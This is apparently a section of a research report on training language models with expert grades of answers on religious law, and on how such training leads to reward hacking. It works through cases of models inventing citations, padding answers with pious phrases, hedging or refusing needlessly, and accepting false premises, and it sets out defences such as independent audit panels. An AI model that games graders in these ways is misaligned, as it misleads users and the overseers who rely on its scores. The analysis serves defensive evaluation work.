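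Forecasts are still useful because they give a user more information than a single verdict would. For example, if a user learns that about 90 percent of rabbis would treat cultivated beef as some kind of meat, but that they disagree about how strictly, he knows to ask his own rabbi before serving it with cheese.

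## Using the grades in training and detecting answers that game them

A developer can use expert grades to train a model as well as to test one. A grader's mistake in a test only makes the score inaccurate, but in training it changes the model, because the model gets a reward for every bad answer the grader passes.

### From a grade to a reward

The most direct method is to use the grader's mark as the reward. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model writes several answers to one question and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates how far each answer was above or below the others:

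advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers about the estate of 90,000. Two give the grandfather everything and get a reward of 1, and two give the brother half and get 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now suppose one of the correct answers cites *al-Sirajiyya* accurately and the other cites a book that does not exist. If the grader didn't check the citations, both answers get +1, and training makes the invented citation more likely along with the correct ruling.

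Experts can rarely supply all these rewards, since 16 answers to each of 5,000 questions require 80,000 marks. Developers can instead use a reward model, which learns from a sample of expert grades to predict the mark an expert would give. They can also use a model judge with a rubric, in which case the reward is often the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that model graders sometimes matched or beat non-expert people at less than a thousandth of the cost, but the paper advises checking such graders against experts before use.

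Even a judge that passes this check can become unreliable during training. Suppose a judge accepts any answer that ends with a long list of book titles, whether or not the ruling is right. If one answer in 100 has such a list before training, a check on 200 answers would include about two of them, too few to noticeably lower the judge's measured agreement with the experts. But those answers always get a high reward, so training makes them more common. By the time 60 answers in 100 have the list, the judge's marks are a poor measure of whether the rulings are right. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

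### The nearest studies in religious law

No published study appears to have trained a model on grades from experts in a named religious school. The closest is *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, which used 5,000 Arabic and English samples, each with a reference answer. The rewards came from another language model, Qwen3-235B, which scored answers for factual accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness.

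| Model | Correct before reward training | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 38.30% | 39.55% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 36.45% | 38.18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.55% | 30.83% |

These gains are small. Qwen3-4B's equals about 11 of the test's 3,810 questions. ALLaM-7B improved in English but fell from 45.2 to 43.9 percent in Arabic. A model judge scored the test, and its marks matched people's on 79 percent of the 200 items the researchers compared. So it is hard to tell whether a scholar would prefer the trained models' answers.

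*Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini Flash on questions of religious inheritance law, but the models learned from answers rather than grades. The best evidence about training on grades therefore comes from other fields, mainly medicine and science.

### Approval can rise while quality falls

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. One model judge supplied the rewards. Three stronger judges from different companies graded the same answers but never affected training. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three independent judges rejected. With a weak training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65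 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With a strong one, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent.

The judge wrongly credited criteria in three ways, each about equally often. It passed answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer only implied, and accepted statements on the right topic that did not make the required claim. A judge grading answers on religious law could easily make the same mistakes. It might credit an answer that lists only four of Abu Hanifa's six conditions for a *salam* contract, or accept "the Hanafis discuss this" in place of the ruling.

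A better judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical experiment with the strong training judge, the three independent judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics probably explain much of this, because about 90 percent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors and other faults. A fatwa rubric that lists only the points a good answer should contain would reward the same padding.

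*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline over 600 training steps. On a set of hard medical questions, the score from a stronger independent judge peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72 percent.

All the judges in these two studies were language models, so they may share weaknesses that a physician or a mufti would not have. But earlier work found a similar problem with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on human feedback raised people's approval by 9.4 and 6.0 percent in two question-answering experiments and by 14.3 percent in programming, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also accepted more wrong answers after training. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced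 better language models than the most accurate ones did. A reward model that predicts Hanafi graders' marks very well may therefore not be the best one to train on.

### How the failures would show up in the data

A citation that takes seconds to write may take an hour to check. Suppose a citation adds 0.2 to an answer's reward, and the answer loses 1 if the grader finds that the source does not exist. If the grader checks one citation in ten, an invented one earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.08 on average, so training would reinforce inventing them. The grader would have to check more than one in six for invented citations to lower the average reward. As training went on, citations per answer would rise and the share that a librarian can confirm would fall. The references might also shift toward manuscripts and books with many editions, or lose their page numbers. Elmahjub and colleagues found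 that even leading models got only 23 to 47 percent right when asked which other jurists an author mentions, so such errors could be common.

A learned or pious style can also raise a grade without improving the answer's legal content. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases to a judge to see whether a model would learn to exploit them in training. One bias added 0.5 to the reward when an answer contained blessing phrases. On health questions, the model learned to use these phrases, and its score on a separate health test rose only from 42.8 to 43.2, while a model trained without the bias scored 47.4. On instruction-following tasks, the model did not learn to exploit the bias.

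Wang and colleagues found that training exploits a bias sooner if the favored feature is already common in good answers. This is worrying for religious law, because good fatwas often praise God and end with "God knows best". If a grader favors such phrases, training would make them more common in both right and wrong answers. Testers can check for this by removing the phrases from a sample of answers and having it graded again. If the marks fall although the rulings are the same, the graders are rewarding style.

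A model may learn to overuse the reply "Scholars differ on this" because it is so often true. To detect this, the tester needs a list of questions that the school has settled. If the phrase becomes as common on those questions as on disputed ones, the model has learned to use it as a safe default.

Models may also learn to be needlessly strict. Suppose a grader deducts 3 points for wrongly permitting forbidden meat and 1 point for wrongly forbidding permitted meat. If a model is 70 percent confident that the meat is permitted, answering "permitted" loses an average of 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points, while answering "forbidden" loses 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. The model does better by answering "forbidden" unless it is more than 75 percent confident that the meat is permitted. A tester would see more wrong prohibitions and fewer wrong permissions. The school may want some of this strictness, since its authorities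 are often strict when in doubt, but the deductions should follow the school's own rules about doubt rather than the grader's personal caution.

A model may also adapt to the branch its graders belong to. If four of five graders are Ashkenazi and the question asks only about "halakha", the answer that rice is forbidden at Passover gets an average reward of 0.8 and the answer that it is permitted gets 0.2. Training will then teach the model to tell everyone that rice is forbidden. The tester can detect this by asking the same unlabeled questions throughout training and counting how many answers shift to the majority branch's ruling. A full label prevents the problem for rice, but not for questions where the graders follow customs that the label leaves out.

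### When hedging pays

Whether a model learns to hedge depends on the rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a hedge such as "scholars differ" earns 0.5 and an error earns 0. If a model is 40 percent confident in its answer, the expected reward for giving it is 0.4, so hedging is better. Answering becomes better once confidence is above 50 percent. If an error earns −1 instead, the expected reward for answering with confidence p is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so answering is better than hedging only when p is above 75 percent.

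More generally, if a correct answer scores 1, a hedge scores h and an error scores −c, hedging has a higher expected score than answering whenever the model's confidence is below (h + c) / (1 + c).

| Reward for a hedge | Reward for an error | Hedging pays below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20% |
| 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 0 | −9 | 90% |

A developer can use the formula in reverse to set the penalty for errors. If muftis think a model should answer only when it is at least 90 percent confident, the penalty for an error must be nine times the reward for a correct answer, and declining must score zero. This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate, which it often isn't.

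Scales designed for testing can have odd effects when used as rewards. On the three-point scale that Atif and colleagues use, a vague reply that gets a 2 is halfway between wrong and right, so a model would score better on average by hedging whenever it is less than 50 percent confident. Elmahjub and colleagues mark a refusal as −1, but only as a code, since they regard refusing as fairly good behavior. Used as a reward, the −1 would train the model never to decline, because even an answer certain to be wrong would score higher.

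Graders should treat "scholars differ" as a claim that can be right or wrong. On the question of the grandfather and the brother, a reply that states both Hanafi opinions and their standing deserves full marks. On a settled question, "scholars differ" is an error and should be scored like any other. A reply of "I don't know" makes no claim about the law, so it needs its own reward.

### Tests of declining to answer

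Atif and colleagues tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure, using 48 of FiqhQA's questions in each language. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt, and said the model would go to jail for a wrong answer. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 percent of the questions, answered about 9 percent correctly and got about 1 percent wrong. In English, GPT-4o declined none and got about 45 percent wrong.

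Gemini's caution probably led it to decline many questions it could have answered, since 26 percent of its Arabic answers were fully correct on the full dataset, without any warning. If declining earned 0.5 and an error earned nothing, its Arabic results would earn an average of 0.54. A model with no knowledge of the law could earn 0.50 by declining every question, so the reward would hardly distinguish the two.

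The results also depended heavily on the prompt. A stricter version added that the researchers would be imprisoned and fined for a mistake. In English, Fanar declined 25 percent of the questions under the original prompt but only 4 percent under the stricter one, and its error rate rose from 48 to 54 percent. In Arabic, it declined 84 percent under the stricter prompt. If a model recognized the limits of its knowledge, its refusal rate should not change this much with the language and wording of the prompt.

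These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Elmahjub and colleagues tested nine models, dating from as late as September 2025. Even the best of them declined fewer than 4 percent of the questions, though it got about a third at least partly wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often of the nine, mainly on questions about which jurists a book mentions.

### Tests of accepting a false premise

A grader who concentrates on the answer may miss a mistake in the question. If someone asks about the Maliki methods of *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, a fluent reply that accepts the premise may earn a good mark, although the book is Hanafi. Training on such marks would teach the model to accept whatever the questioner assumes.

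Elmahjub and colleagues used 51 questions to test whether models accept false premises. They report in their summary that six of the nine models accepted more than 40 percent of the premises, but their detailed results show only five such models when the prompt included examples and four when it did not. The worst, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted 44 of the 51, or 86 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted fewer than 10 percent. Adding examples to the prompt raised the average acceptance rate slightly, from 37 to 41 percent.

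All nine models are now more than a year old, and the large differences between them suggest that newer ones may do much better. Few of the test's questions were about law. In 45 of the 51, the mistake was about a book's school, author or period, and only six concerned a legal condition, such as the number of witnesses at a marriage. A model might therefore know who wrote every book and still accept a user's false claim that his school permits something.

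A tester can write each question twice, once with a true premise and once with a false one, and track how often the model challenges each version during training. If the model challenges fewer false premises as training continues, its graders are probably missing them. The true versions are needed because a model could also learn to object to every premise.

### Defences and what they cost

Citations are the easiest part of an answer to check separately. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Islamic questions that checks its quotations of verses and standardizes its citations. It sends alms and inheritance questions to calculators that follow the rules of the relevant Sunni school. A similar program could check citations before a grader sees the answer, and a calculator's result for the brother's share would not depend on how learned the answer sounded.

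Such a program needs digital copies of the books, and a trained reader still has to check that the passages support the rulings, at least for a sample. Raising the penalty for invented citations reduces the number of checks needed. In the earlier example, if the penalty for a detected fake were 5 instead of 1, checking one citation in 26 would be enough to remove the average gain from inventing one. But graders will sometimes mistake a wrong page number for an invented source, and with a penalty that large the model might stop citing anything.

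Keeping some questions hidden prevents a model from memorizing the answers. Elmahjub and colleagues published 20 percent of their benchmark and withheld the rest. However, outside scholars cannot correct mistakes in the hidden reference answers. Hiding questions also does little to stop a model from using stylistic tricks, because a phrase that fools the graders on published questions will probably fool them on hidden ones too.

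Rotating the graders makes it harder for a model to exploit one person's habits. No study has tested this with experts in religious law, but Yang and colleagues tried something similar with rubrics, removing a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step. Late in training, the independent judge's average score for their largest model was up to 7 points higher on science questions and 2 points higher on medical ones than with the full rubric. The science score still fell from its peak, by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed and 21.5 points with the full rubric.

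They scored all the answers to a question on the same criteria within each step, and a developer who rotates graders should likewise have one grader mark all the answers to a question. If a strict grader marked two of the four answers about the estate and a lenient one marked the others, the advantages would partly reflect which grader marked each answer. Rotation also requires more qualified people, and it doesn't correct for habits they all share. The graders should all fit the label, since rotating between Sephardi and Ashkenazi rabbis would reward opposite answers about rice from one week to the next.

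### A panel that never supplies rewards

The most informative defence is probably a second panel of experts from the same school whose grades never affect training. If training on the first panel's grades has improved the model's knowledge of the law, both panels should pass more answers. If the model has only learned what the first panel likes, the second panel's pass rate should level off or fall.

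The table shows this with invented numbers. At four points in training, both panels grade the same 200 answers about Hanafi law.

| Training step | Reward panel passes | Audit panel passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| 200 | 64% | 60% | 4 points |
| 400 | 76% | 61% | 15 points |
| 600 | 85% | 54% | 31 points |

The audit panel may be a little stricter than the reward panel, so the gap of 4 points at the start is not evidence of gaming. Up to step 200, the gap is constant and the model seems to be improving. By step 400, the reward panel passes another 12 percent of answers, but the audit panel passes only another 1 percent. By step 600, the audit panel passes fewer answers than it did at step 200, so the developer should go back to a version from between steps 200 and 400.

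Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either of their two judges would move that judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. In their medical experiment, the gap between the two judges' scores grew from 29 to 44 points. They acknowledge that the independent judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed, and the gap alone can't rule this out. With human panels, testers can partly check for this by mixing some answers from step 0 into the last batch and seeing whether the audit panel has become stricter.

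The panels have to grade enough answers to tell a real change in the gap from chance. Suppose the panels disagreed about 14 percent of the answers at the start and 25 percent at step 400. With 200 answers each time, the margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 8 points, so a rise from 4 to 15 points would be fairly clear evidence of a real change. With 50 answers, the margin would be about 17 points, and the same rise could easily be chance. At five minutes an answer, four rounds of 200 would take each auditor about 67 hours.

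A widening gap does not show which failure caused it. If the rewards come from a reward model, the developer should check whether the reward panel would still pass the answers the reward model favors. If the panel would fail them, the answers exploit the reward model's mistakes in imitating the panel. Otherwise, the model being trained has probably learned the panel's tastes, which may include the customs of one seminary. Reading the answers on which the panels disagree should then show whether the problem is style, strictness or something else.

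Both panels can also share a weakness. If neither checks citations, both will give good marks to answers with invented ones, and the gap will stay at 4 points while the answers get worse. Citations therefore need a separate check even when there is an audit panel.

Another warning sign requires no graders. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable those answers were when the model did not have the rubric. As training taught the model what the rubric asked for, its behavior without the rubric became more like its behavior with it. With a weak training judge, this trend stopped or reversed midway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the independent judges' scores peaked. A developer could use this signal to decide when to call in the audit panel.

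The audit panel also becomes less independent if the developer relies on its marks too often. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one the panel scores highest. Even if all 20 are equally good, the winner's score will be too high, because the developer has picked the luckiest version, and perhaps the one whose style best suits those auditors. The published score should come from other experts in the school who had no part in choosing the version.
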